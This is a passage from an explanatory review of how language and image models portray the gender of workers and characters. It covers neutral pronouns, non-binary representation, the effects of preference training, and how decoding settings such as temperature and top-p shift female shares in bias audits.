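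## Neutral wording and the people it leaves out

A model can describe a worker without making them a woman or a man by writing "they", repeating "the engineer" or telling the story in the first person. Most counts of women and men leave out such outputs. The omission has little effect when these outputs are rare, but it can badly distort the results when they are common.

### What the counts miss

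Suppose a model writes 100 stories about mechanics. In 60 the mechanic has no gender, in 38 he is a man and in 2 she is a woman. The model looks mostly neutral, yet the female share is 2/40, or 5%. If $n$ is the fraction of outputs with neutral wording and $f$ is the female share, the fraction of all outputs that show a woman is

$$w = (1-n)f = 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02.$$

An audit needs to report both $n$ and $f$, because readers can't tell from the 60% alone how male the remaining stories are, or from the 5% alone that most of the mechanics have no gender.

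Even together, the two figures don't show what the neutral stories replaced. One model might otherwise have written 95 men and 5 women, and made 60% of each group neutral. Another might have written 50 of each, and made 12 of the men and 48 of the women neutral. Both end up with 38 men and 2 women, but neutral wording caused the shortage of women only in the second. Neutral wording can change the odds that a gendered worker is a woman, just as a corpus filter does when it removes women and men at different rates. The odds ratio is the share of women who stay gendered divided by the share of men who do. It is 1 for the first model and 0.04/0.76, or about 0.05, for the second.

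Refusals, such as those Gemini gave in 2024, also avoid choosing a gender, but they leave no output to count.

### An early experiment with pronouns

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether Anthropic's models would avoid stereotypes if the prompt instructed them to. In one experiment, the models filled in a missing pronoun, for example in a sentence where a nurse tells a patient that "his", "her" or "their" shift is about to end. The researchers calculated the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the probability of a female pronoun and women's share of US workers in the occupation.

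With no further instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. A request to avoid gender stereotyping lowered it, but only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the 175-billion-parameter model also wrote out how it would avoid bias before answering, the correlation fell to about 0. Although the instructions hadn't mentioned neutral pronouns, the model had moved most of the probability to them and split the rest about evenly between male and female pronouns.

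When a different prompt supplied the figure for each job, such as a 90% chance of female pronouns for a nurse, the same model's output matched the workforce, and the correlation rose to nearly 1. This shows that the model could follow a percentage, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned the gender makeup of each job.

Ganguli and colleagues tested between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF and found no clear effect on the correlation, but pronoun use can change greatly without changing the correlation. The even split between male and female pronouns came after 50 steps. After 300 steps, with the same instructions, the model still favoured neutral pronouns but gave almost no probability to female ones for any job. The correlation was still 0 because a pronoun that is nearly absent for every job cannot vary with the workforce figures.

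Women's share of the gendered pronouns falls from about half to almost none, a substantial change in how women are portrayed. Ganguli and colleagues treat this mainly as a source of noise in their estimates, and suggest that longer RLHF makes a model's output less varied. They take no position on whether a correlation of 0 or 1 is better. A target of 0 would be a poor safeguard on its own, since a model could reach it without ever writing "she".

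### Neutral wording for workers

Later tests suggest that neutral wording for workers is still fairly uncommon. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, which introduced the OccuGender benchmark, measured neutral answers as a third category, called "diverse". On the indirect prompts, this category received between 3.5% and 8.4% of the probability in the base models. After instruction tuning, it rose to about 12% in Llama 2 and 16% in Gemma 2 but stayed below 9% in the other three model families. In Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the figures were almost identical for female-dominated and male-dominated jobs.

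The paper suggests that tuning may have brought some awareness of non-binary identities, meaning genders other than woman or man. The category cannot show this, because it also includes answers where the person's gender is unknown, and "they" could mean either.

The researchers also tried six instructions against stereotyping that all meant much the same thing. Two of them made Gemma 2 more likely to give neutral answers to the indirect prompts. Across the instructions, though, a large gap remained between the probabilities of male and female answers for male-dominated jobs. Neutral wording can therefore become more common without correcting the gender imbalance in the remaining answers.

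In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had 22 models continue openings such as "My friend is a doctor" for 80 jobs. "They" rarely made up more than 10% of the pronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. When the opening described the friend's personality, hobbies or favourite colour instead, Claude 4 and some other models used "they" about 27% to 32% of the time. Mentioning a job seems to have made Claude 4 more likely to use "he" or "she".

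### Animal stories

Neutral wording is much more common in stories about talking animals. For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh asked six models to finish a short story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination and the temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and the researchers checked its output against 200 stories they had labelled themselves.

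The study tests whether the shift towards women in stories about human workers also appears in a setting that developers probably did not tune for. Its characters have no jobs, so it doesn't measure how AI portrays workers. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Writer | No gender | Masculine | Feminine | Female share of gendered animals |
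|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

The shift towards women did not carry over to animals. GPT-4o was among the models that made most workers women in the job stories of Chen and colleagues, but it wrote roughly 14 masculine animals for every feminine one. Whatever raised the number of women seems to depend on the characters being human or having jobs. Developers could have tuned the models deliberately for occupations, or the training examples could happen to contain many women professionals and few female animals.

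Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutrality as a guardrail against bias. The survey gives some reason to doubt this, because people also left nearly half of the animals without a gender. English speakers often call an animal "it", so a model could learn the habit from ordinary text.

### Did neutrality remove the female animals?

Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutral wording may worsen gender bias by nearly erasing feminine characters while masculine ones remain. The differences between models don't support the simple claim that more neutral wording means more bias. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, and its gendered animals came closest to the human balance. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and its gendered animals were almost all masculine.

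The survey used only a river setting, so a closer comparison uses only the models' river stories. In those stories, 65.6% of animals had no gender, 31.6% were masculine and 2.8% were feminine. The paper reports that models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal, but that figure includes other settings. In the river stories alone, they were about five times less likely.

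If the models had made the same share of their gendered river animals feminine as people did, 8.7% of all the animals would have been feminine. The extra neutral wording would explain the fall from 13.4% to 8.7%, but not the further fall to 2.8%. Either the models were biased toward masculine animals, or they used neutral wording most for the animals that people tend to imagine as female.

The results for cats suggest that the second explanation is part of the answer. People made 16.3% of their cats feminine, the highest figure the paper gives for any animal, and left 52.7% without a gender. The models left 88.6% of the cats in the river setting without a gender, but they left dogs without one less often than people did (35.9% against 43.3%). Across all settings, about 44% of the cats the models gendered were feminine, compared with 34% of the gendered cats in the survey. So the models produced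 few female cats because they rarely gave cats a gender, rather than because they defaulted to male.

The same explanation doesn't work for dogs. Two thirds of the dogs in the models' stories were masculine and only 19 of 3,400 were feminine, which looks like an ordinary male default. Without the cats, only about 1.2% of the stories have a feminine animal.

### When neutral wording makes sense

Finkley and colleagues object to neutrality because people want to see themselves in stories, and some readers might otherwise never meet people unlike themselves. When most characters are neutral or masculine, girls find few heroines, even if each story looks fair by itself. The researchers want developers to spread genders, including non-binary and ambiguous ones, more evenly across characters, and to measure neutrality without treating it as the goal.

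The argument for neutral wording is that a prompt naming only a job gives no reason to pick a gender. The OccuGender paper notes that neutral answers are preferable if a model is meant to assume nothing. Someone drafting instructions for "the nurse on duty" probably doesn't want the text to call the nurse "she". Neutral pronouns can also include people whom "he or she" leaves out. Finkley and colleagues support that use, but they doubt that calling a pig "it" includes anyone, and they object to making neutrality the default in every ambiguous case.

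Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different kinds of text. Neutral wording suits a job description or a reference to a real person whose gender the writer doesn't know. It is harder to defend as a general rule in fiction, where a main character usually has a name and a life. Readers may also supply a gender when the text leaves it out. When people in the survey gave an ungendered animal a gender, they chose masculine about three times as often as feminine. Readers might show a similar preference with an ungendered engineer, although the study did not test that.

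### Non-binary and transgender workers

Wording can be neutral without portraying non-binary people. Of the 23,800 animal stories, only two used "they" for a single character, and one of those characters was a human in a side role. Nearly all the neutral stories used "it" or repeated the animal's name, which few readers would take as a sign of a non-binary character.

Some non-binary people use newer pronouns, or neopronouns, such as "xe" and "ze". None of the models that Shan and colleagues tested produced one unless the prompt had already used it. Inability alone doesn't explain this, because when a prompt contained a particular set of pronouns, Claude 4 and GPT-4o used the matching ones about three quarters of the time, averaged over 11 sets, eight of them neopronouns.

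Transgender workers, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth, are even harder to count. If a story calls a transgender woman "she" without mentioning that she is transgender, auditors correctly count her as a woman but can't tell how often transgender people appear.

The usual benchmarks don't help much with non-binary workers. Van der Linden and colleagues could not compare non-binary workers with the US workforce because the official statistics have no such category. Gadhia and colleagues call for occupational benchmarks that don't rely on binary census data. Aiming for equal shares avoids the need for these statistics but can produce strange targets. The occupational score of Shan and colleagues leaves out "they" and is highest when the other ten sets of pronouns are used equally often. A perfect score would require "he" and "she" for 10% of workers each and neopronouns for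 the remaining 80%.

*When LLMs Imagine People* asked models for 20 "diverse" profiles of invented people at a time, including each person's sexual orientation. The models concentrated gay, lesbian and bisexual people in a narrow set of jobs, especially creative work and design, though the GPT-5 models put more of them in information technology than earlier GPT models had. This shows that a group can be present and still be rare in whole fields, as these groups were in engineering in most of the models. Sexual orientation is not gender, so the results don't show which jobs the models give to non-binary people.

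In *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues gave models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to match each set. GPT-4o made 29% of these people non-binary. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, the figure rose to 89%. In GPT-3.5 it stayed below 1%.

Amidei and colleagues warn that this could treat a marginalized identity as a disorder. The scale's name makes the result sound alarming, but many of its questions are about ignoring rules and conventions. GPT-4o also made 98% of the high scorers politically progressive, so it may have linked non-binary people with nonconformity more than with illness, which would still be a stereotype. GPT-4o readily invented non-binary people when working from personalities, but models rarely used "they" when writing about a friend with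 a job.

In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants criticized ChatGPT's answers about non-binary people as condescending and stereotypical. One called the job-related answers "so cis-centric", meaning they treated people who are not transgender as the norm. Another complaint was that the answers reduced a non-binary person to a struggle over gender. Some non-binary participants liked the neutrality of answers that described only "a person", while others felt it overlooked what is particular to non-binary lives.

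Images pose a further problem because gender identity isn't visible. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a vision model to label people in generated images as female, male, non-binary or unclear. The model chose "nonbinary" for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about 0.006%. A sample of the images in which the software could not recognize anyone's gender mostly showed people who were blurred, hidden or very small, along with infants and nonhuman creatures, so these were not an uncounted group of non-binary people.

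The 332 labels don't measure how many non-binary people the generators portrayed, because the software could judge only by appearance. A generator that had to make a non-binary identity visible would also have only appearance to work with, and might rely on a few conventional signs. *Emotions and Appraisals in Human and AI-Generated Song Lyrics about Queer Lives* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ungless and colleagues that found image models reduce identities other than cisgender ones to a few visual stereotypes.

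### Preference training and harmful descriptions

Preference training doesn't reliably help these groups, though it is meant to make answers more helpful and less harmful. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) compared four older Llama and Pythia base models with versions that had received SFT, DPO or both, for a total of 16 models.

The researchers gave the models 90,000 openings that stated or revealed someone's gender, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". They generated five continuations for each and used a classifier to find those that presented the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often this happened for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for women and men.

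| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

With SFT followed by DPO, the more usual sequence, the gap grew in three of the four models and stayed the same in the fourth. Nearly all of the increase in Llama 13B occurred during SFT, while most of the increase in Pythia 6.9B occurred during DPO. The paper reports that DPO alone significantly reduced the gap in three of the four models, but its table shows a clear reduction only in the two Pythia models. The gap hardly changed in Llama 7B and more than doubled in Llama 13B.

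In one example, Llama 13B after DPO continued a sentence about an "out and proud" bigender person by describing someone "afraid that if her bosses find out they will fire her". The classifier's probability of a negative portrayal rose from 5% for the base model's version to over 90%. A story about discrimination can be sympathetic and true to life, so a negative label doesn't always mean hostility, but it is a problem when such stories keep recurring. When Ovalle and colleagues read texts that had changed from neutral to negative, they often found stories of hardship and social rejection, much like those the interview participants had complained about. Sexual content was another common theme.

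In a second test, the researchers examined what DPO had taught the models to favour. They compared offensive statements, such as the claim that transgender people are unfit for professional work, with versions about women or men. For each version, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after DPO to its probability before, which is positive if training made the statement more probable. If training had treated the groups alike, this value would have been higher for the version about a gender-diverse group about half the time. It was higher in 51% to 92% of pairs, and clearly more than half the time in seven of the eight models trained with DPO.

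The two tests give conflicting results for SFT, however. Adding SFT before DPO widened the gap in negative portrayals in all four models, but it lowered the preference for offensive statements in three of them. In the fourth, Llama 13B, it raised that preference from 74% to 92%. The evidence that preference training can preserve or amplify these harms is therefore stronger than the evidence about which stage is responsible.

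One possible cause is the training data. In the three preference datasets, Ovalle and colleagues found 1,305 examples with terms such as "transgender" or "non binary". Most came from Reddit, including debates about transgender athletes. Another dataset contained insults and sexual material, partly to show models what to refuse. DPO trains on both the preferred and the rejected answer, but SFT on the same data uses only the preferred one, so a model may learn to repeat any harmful content in that answer. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the data.

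Developers' own tests could easily have missed the problem. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 15 leading preference-trained models and found that the bias benchmarks in use covered women and men thoroughly but gender-diverse people only partly. Some developers documented no bias tests.

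## Decoding settings

Decoding settings control how software turns a model's probabilities into text, and they can change how many of the workers in that text are women. Developers can change these settings at any time without retraining, because they don't alter the model's parameters. Simple formulas give their effect on a single word, but their effect on the gender of workers in whole stories is harder to predict, and the few direct measurements conflict.

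### How the software picks a token

At each step, a language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities,

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. At $T=1$, the probabilities are the model's own.

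Greedy decoding involves no chance. It always takes the token with the highest score,

$$v^* = \arg\max_v z_v,$$

which is also what the formula above approaches as $T$ falls towards zero.

Top-k and top-p restrict the draw to a set $S$ of the most probable tokens. With top-k, $S$ has $k$ members. With top-p, it is the smallest such set for which

$$\sum_{v \in S} P(v) \geq p.$$

In both cases the software rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add up to 1,

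$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} P(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in S,$$

and every other token gets a probability of zero.

To see what temperature does to gender, compare two tokens, $a$ and $b$. The sum in the first formula is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves

$$\log\frac{P_T(a)}{P_T(b)} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{P_1(a)}{P_1(b)}.$$

Temperature therefore divides the log-odds between two tokens by $T$, which is the same as raising the odds to the power $1/T$. This is the earlier formula for narrowing in released assistants, with $k=1$ and $\gamma=1/T$. Top-k and top-p don't change the odds between two tokens unless they remove one of them.

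### "She" or "he" at different settings

Suppose a model is about to write either "she" or "he" for a worker. If "she" has a probability of 0.40, its odds are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 0.44, which lowers the probability of "she" to about 0.31. The table gives the probability of "she" for three starting points.

| At $T=1$ | $T=1.25$ | $T=0.7$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=0.2$ | Top-p of 0.9 | Top-p of 0.5, or greedy |
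|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 42.0% | 35.9% | 30.8% | 11.6% | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 87.9% | 94.1% | 99.9% | 80% | 100% |

Low temperature makes the more common gender even more common, so women become rarer in the first two rows and more common in the third. Top-p has a more abrupt effect. At 0.9 it doesn't change the second and third rows, but it removes the 5% of women in the first row because "he" alone reaches the threshold. The same setting could remove the few women from text about a job such as carpentry while leaving most other jobs unchanged.

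These changes can cancel out in the average across many jobs. The five invented jobs used earlier to compare measures had female shares of 3, 17, 41, 73 and 87%. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares become 0.1, 4, 33, 88 and 98%. The mean hardly changes, from 44.2% to 44.5%, but the average distance from an even split (the STA score) rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Tripling the odds, by contrast, raised the mean but hardly changed the score. An audit that reports only the overall share of women could miss the effect of temperature.

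### Why whole stories are less tidy

In an actual story, the earlier text often largely determines the pronoun. If the model has already named the engineer Elena, "she" is nearly certain at any ordinary temperature. The engineer's gender depended on which name the model sampled, and it had many more than two names to choose from.

Lowering the temperature can reduce the share of the majority gender, because it favours the most probable token, which may be a name of the other gender. This can happen when a model has one very probable name for men and many less probable names for women, or the reverse. For example, a model might give 20 women's names a probability of 3% each, the name Marcus 20%, and 20 other men's names 1% each. At $T=1$, 60% of the characters are women. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling, which lowers the share of women to 30%. Greedy decoding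 names every character Marcus because it always picks the most probable token.

Temperature and the two cut-offs also apply to every token, including those before the name. A low setting may steer a story towards a stock opening in which the hero is usually a woman, or towards phrasing that never states a gender. Predicting such effects with the formula requires knowing which openings lead to which characters.

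### Measurements on generated workers

Gadhia and colleagues generated their OLMo 3 narratives in equal numbers at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Higher temperature lowered the odds that the model wrote a worker as a woman, with an odds ratio of 0.71 per standard deviation of temperature (95% interval 0.62 to 0.81).

One standard deviation of these four temperatures is only about 0.29, so the effect over the whole range is larger. The estimate implies that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raises the odds that a worker is a woman by a factor of about 2.6. If half of the workers were women at 1.0, about 72% would be at 0.2. For this model, temperature, which anyone running it can easily change, may matter about as much as instruction tuning, which raised the odds by a factor of 2.31.

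The direction fits a model that already leans female in many jobs, since a low temperature should make women even more common in those jobs. It should do the reverse for carpenters and mechanics, who are mostly men in OLMo 3's narratives, but the regression can't show this because it pools all the jobs and checkpoints. The pooled effect is also much smaller than the two-token formula would predict for a job with a strong gender imbalance. Under that formula, if a worker had an 80% chance of being a woman at $T=1$, the odds would be 256 times as high at $T=0.2$. Opposite changes in different jobs may have partly cancelled out, or the gender may have depended on a name drawn from many candidates. Estimating a separate temperature effect for each job would help to distinguish these explanations.

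Thaler and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the first OLMo model. They compared unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1.0 with a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. In a regression for each checkpoint, decoding and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variance in the female share. Both effects were statistically significant, but with about a million texts per checkpoint, even a trivial effect would be significant.

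Thaler and colleagues describe this result in two ways that do not quite agree. When they introduce their results, they say the base model is robust to decoding, while bias in the tuned versions varies with the settings. In the detailed analysis, they call the practical effect minimal for all three models. Both statements could be true if settings changed the tuned models' output somewhat more than the base model's, but not by much in either case. Their appendix also reports how closely each model's female shares follow the corpus at each setting, and the first statement may refer to that correlation instead of the share of women. The regression tests the female share more directly, and it supports the second statement.

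Decoding could still do harm even though the figure is under 3%. The regression left out jobs, and differences between jobs account for most of the variance. If female shares had a standard deviation of 25 points, differences between settings and prompts could have a standard deviation of about 4 points and still account for only 3% of the variance. The regression would also miss effects that raise the female share in some jobs and lower it in others. The settings were mild, too, since lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 in a two-way choice never changes a share by more than about 8 points. Gadhia and colleagues went down to 0.2, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

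*Neutrality Bites* tested a similarly narrow range of temperatures for its animal stories. Most of the six models wrote at 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25, with 1,400 stories at each, and the mix of pronouns did not change much in any model. The formula predicts little change. If GPT-4o had made a single two-way choice between neutral and masculine, the neutral share would fall by only four or five points between the lowest and highest temperatures. Feminine animals were so rare that even a large relative change in their share would involve only a handful of stories.

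Two further tests concern the gender of people other than workers. In one, *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), four models assigned a sex to patients in short medical cases. The results differed greatly between models, but temperature had no detectable effect on the overall split (p = 0.95). The paper also reports a significant interaction between model and temperature, but the test statistic for the combination (364.8) is almost the same as for the model alone (363.6), so temperature seems to have added almost nothing. At a temperature of 0.5, all the models made every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male. Moderate changes in temperature have little effect when a model is that certain of its answer.

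*SPAGBias* (2026), a study of whether models associate particular places with women or men, likewise found that temperature mattered little for most models. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which tended towards neutral answers at higher temperatures. Near zero, it favoured one gender even when its probabilities for a man and a woman were almost identical. This follows from the two-token rule, which has the most effect when low temperature turns a near tie into a clear preference.

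### Older tests measured tone

The first experiments on decoding and bias used small models without instruction tuning, and mostly measured how the generated text described a person whose gender the prompt specified. They are useful as history and as a warning about measurement, but they don't show how often an engineer in generated text is a woman.

In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet with greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and then picks the most probable one. On three of their five measures, beam search looked the least biased, followed by greedy decoding. Sheng and colleagues point out that these two methods also produced the least varied text. On one set of prompts, GPT used 349 different words with beam search and 2,074 with top-p. A model that writes nearly the same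 sentence about everyone will score well on a measure of how differently it treats groups.

In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the share of GPT-2's texts that presented women negatively rose from 15.6% to 28.1% as the temperature increased, while the share for men rose from 26.6% to 32.9%. The gap between women and men narrowed from 11 points to about 5 because texts about women got worse faster. OLMo 3's narratives changed in a similar but milder way, with more varied content and lower sentiment and regard at higher temperatures.

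Dhamala and colleagues also give examples of the jobs GPT-2 supplied when the prompt stated a gender. With a top-p of 0.8, GPT-2 made the woman a social worker and the man a lab technician. With a top-p of 0.2, which allows only the few most probable words, it made the woman a prostitute and the man a mechanic. These examples were selected and aren't averages, but they show how a low top-p can bring out a model's strongest association.

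Decoding settings can even reverse the direction of a result. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) divided the average toxicity of GPT-2's texts about women by that of its texts about men. With ten new tokens per text, the texts about women were more toxic at a temperature of 1.0, and the texts about men were more toxic at 0.6. Greedy decoding, with one text per prompt, gave unusually high ratios. The effect of temperature also depended on the toxicity classifier. For GPT-3 on one set of prompts, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the ratio from 1.31 to 1.88 with one classifier, but only from 1.29 to 1.36 with another.

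More recently, Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and religion in Nepal. The models rated their agreement with pairs of sentences, one stating a stereotype and the other contradicting it. As the temperature increased from 0 to 1, the share of pairs in which a model agreed more with the stereotype rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Raising top-p from 0.3 to 1.0 similarly increased the share from 0.364 to 0.414.

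Pandey and Chhetri conclude that randomness amplifies explicit bias, but noise in the ratings could also explain their result. Adding noise to two ratings makes the comparison between them more random, so a share below one half will move towards one half even if the model's underlying preference stays the same. The average size of the preference grew slightly, from 25 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, but noise could produce that too.

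The researchers also removed the ends of sentences and had the models complete them. The share of completions counted as stereotyped stayed between 0.740 and 0.755 at every temperature, but this measure is doubtful. A completion was supposed to count as stereotyped only if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence exceeded 0.7, yet the average similarity was about 0.22. If three quarters of the completions had passed that threshold, the average would have been at least 0.5.

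### Text models that fill in gaps

Most language models generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, so their software also needs a rule for which blank to fill first. This rule, the sampler, can affect the result even when the temperature is 1.

Many samplers propose a word for every blank and look at the proposals before deciding which to keep. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) calls this peeking. On opinion questions at a temperature of 1, peeking cut the variety (entropy) of the answers to less than half of what the model's own probabilities implied. For 14% to 16% of the questions, the model gave the same answer every time. Rules that ignored the proposed words had a much weaker effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the temperature alone caused the loss of variety, and peeking added less. A user who left the temperature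 at 1 to get the model's true mix of women and men could therefore still get a less varied one.

Changing the sampler will rarely produce a pronoun to which the model gives very little probability. When a text stated that a person uses the pronoun "xe", the model LLaDA's misgendering rate was 96% measured from its probabilities and 95% in its output. Placing the stated pronoun at the first mention of the person, before the model filled in the rest, lowered the rate to 58%.

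*Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tested three diffusion language models with 24 combinations of sampling settings and measured how often they picked the stereotyped person in multiple-choice questions. Both the bias scores and the models' ranking by bias changed with the settings. A comparison of two such models can therefore reflect their sampling settings more than their training. These results do not measure how often the models portray workers as women.

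### Guidance scale in image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the software combines the two estimates:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x) + w\left[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished picture and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the formula uses only the estimate made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, which usually makes pictures fit the words better but vary less from one attempt to the next.

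The guidance scale works somewhat like a low temperature. In an idealized case where gender is the only thing that varies between pictures, the odds of a woman would be

$$\text{odds}_w = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{\text{odds}_1}{\text{odds}_0}\right)^{w},$$

where $\text{odds}_0$ applies to pictures of people without a prompt and $\text{odds}_1$ to pictures for the job at $w=1$. If women and men are equally common without a prompt, this is the temperature formula with $T=1/w$. A job with 40% women at $w=1$ would have 27% at $w=2.5$ and 5% at $w=7.5$. Real pictures vary in countless other ways and the software only approximates this distribution, so the actual effect could be much weaker. But the calculation suggests one way in which a generator could exaggerate the imbalance in its training pictures without having learned it wrongly.

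*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tests whether a method for balancing gender still works when the guidance scale changes. It tests occupations at five scales per generator, ranging from 2.5 to 12.5 for one, 1.5 to 7.5 for another and 1 to 5 for a third. A scale of 5 is low for the first generator and the maximum for the third, so comparing them at the same number wouldn't be fair. The study also discards pictures when its gender classifier is less than 70% confident. If stronger guidance makes people look more typical of one gender, fewer pictures will be discarded at high scales, and the counts at different scales will cover slightly different sets of people.

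To isolate how guidance affects the way workers are portrayed, researchers could generate images of the same jobs from the same random noise at several guidance scales, then report the share of women shown in each job and the number of images discarded.

### Choosing settings for an audit

One greedy answer per job isn't enough to estimate how often a model portrays workers in that job as women. The answer shows either a woman or a man, so a job with 51% women looks the same as one with 99%. Repeating the request doesn't help, because greedy decoding gives the same answer again. Averaging over many jobs doesn't help either, because a model that, when sampled, made 55% of workers women in each of 100 jobs could appear to portray no men at all.

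One randomly drawn answer per job at a temperature of 1 gives almost no information about any single job, but the average over many jobs is a fair estimate of the overall female share.

Greedy answers can be good enough for some purposes. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how models changed their answers to 500 survey questions when the prompt hinted at the questioner's politics. A single greedy run gave nearly the same average shifts as repeated sampling at a temperature of 1.0. However, the models in that test usually gave the same answer every time, and the researchers were measuring the difference between two conditions, averaged over hundreds of questions. A gender audit usually needs the gender split for each job, which greedy decoding hides when the split is nearly even.

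Raising the temperature does not reliably fix a lack of variety. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used models to simulate survey respondents. At low temperatures, the answers to several questions collapsed onto one option. Higher temperatures mostly fixed this but produced more invalid answers, and one model, Phi-3, still gave less varied answers than real respondents. Similarly, if a tuned model makes 999 of 1,000 nurses women, a temperature of 1.25 would raise the share of men only from 0.1% to 0.4%, by the two-token formula.

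Default settings also complicate comparisons between models. In the animal stories, Mistral Medium had the smallest share of feminine characters, under 1% of those with a gender. It also had the lowest default temperature, 0.7, while the others had 1.0. If the two-token formula held, Mistral's share at 1.0 would be about 3%, the same as for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1. The study found that temperature made little difference, which is evidence against temperature explaining the gap. But Mistral's 4,200 stories had only nine feminine animals, so the study was very unlikely to detect such a change.

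The best setting for an audit depends on its purpose. To find out what users see, an auditor should sample repeatedly at the product's default settings. To compare what two models have learned, it makes more sense to run both at a temperature of 1 without top-k or top-p. Running them again at a lower temperature shows which jobs shift towards all women or all men. Dhamala et al. and Akyürek et al. both ask researchers to report their decoding settings. An audit of gender should also report the results for each job at each setting.
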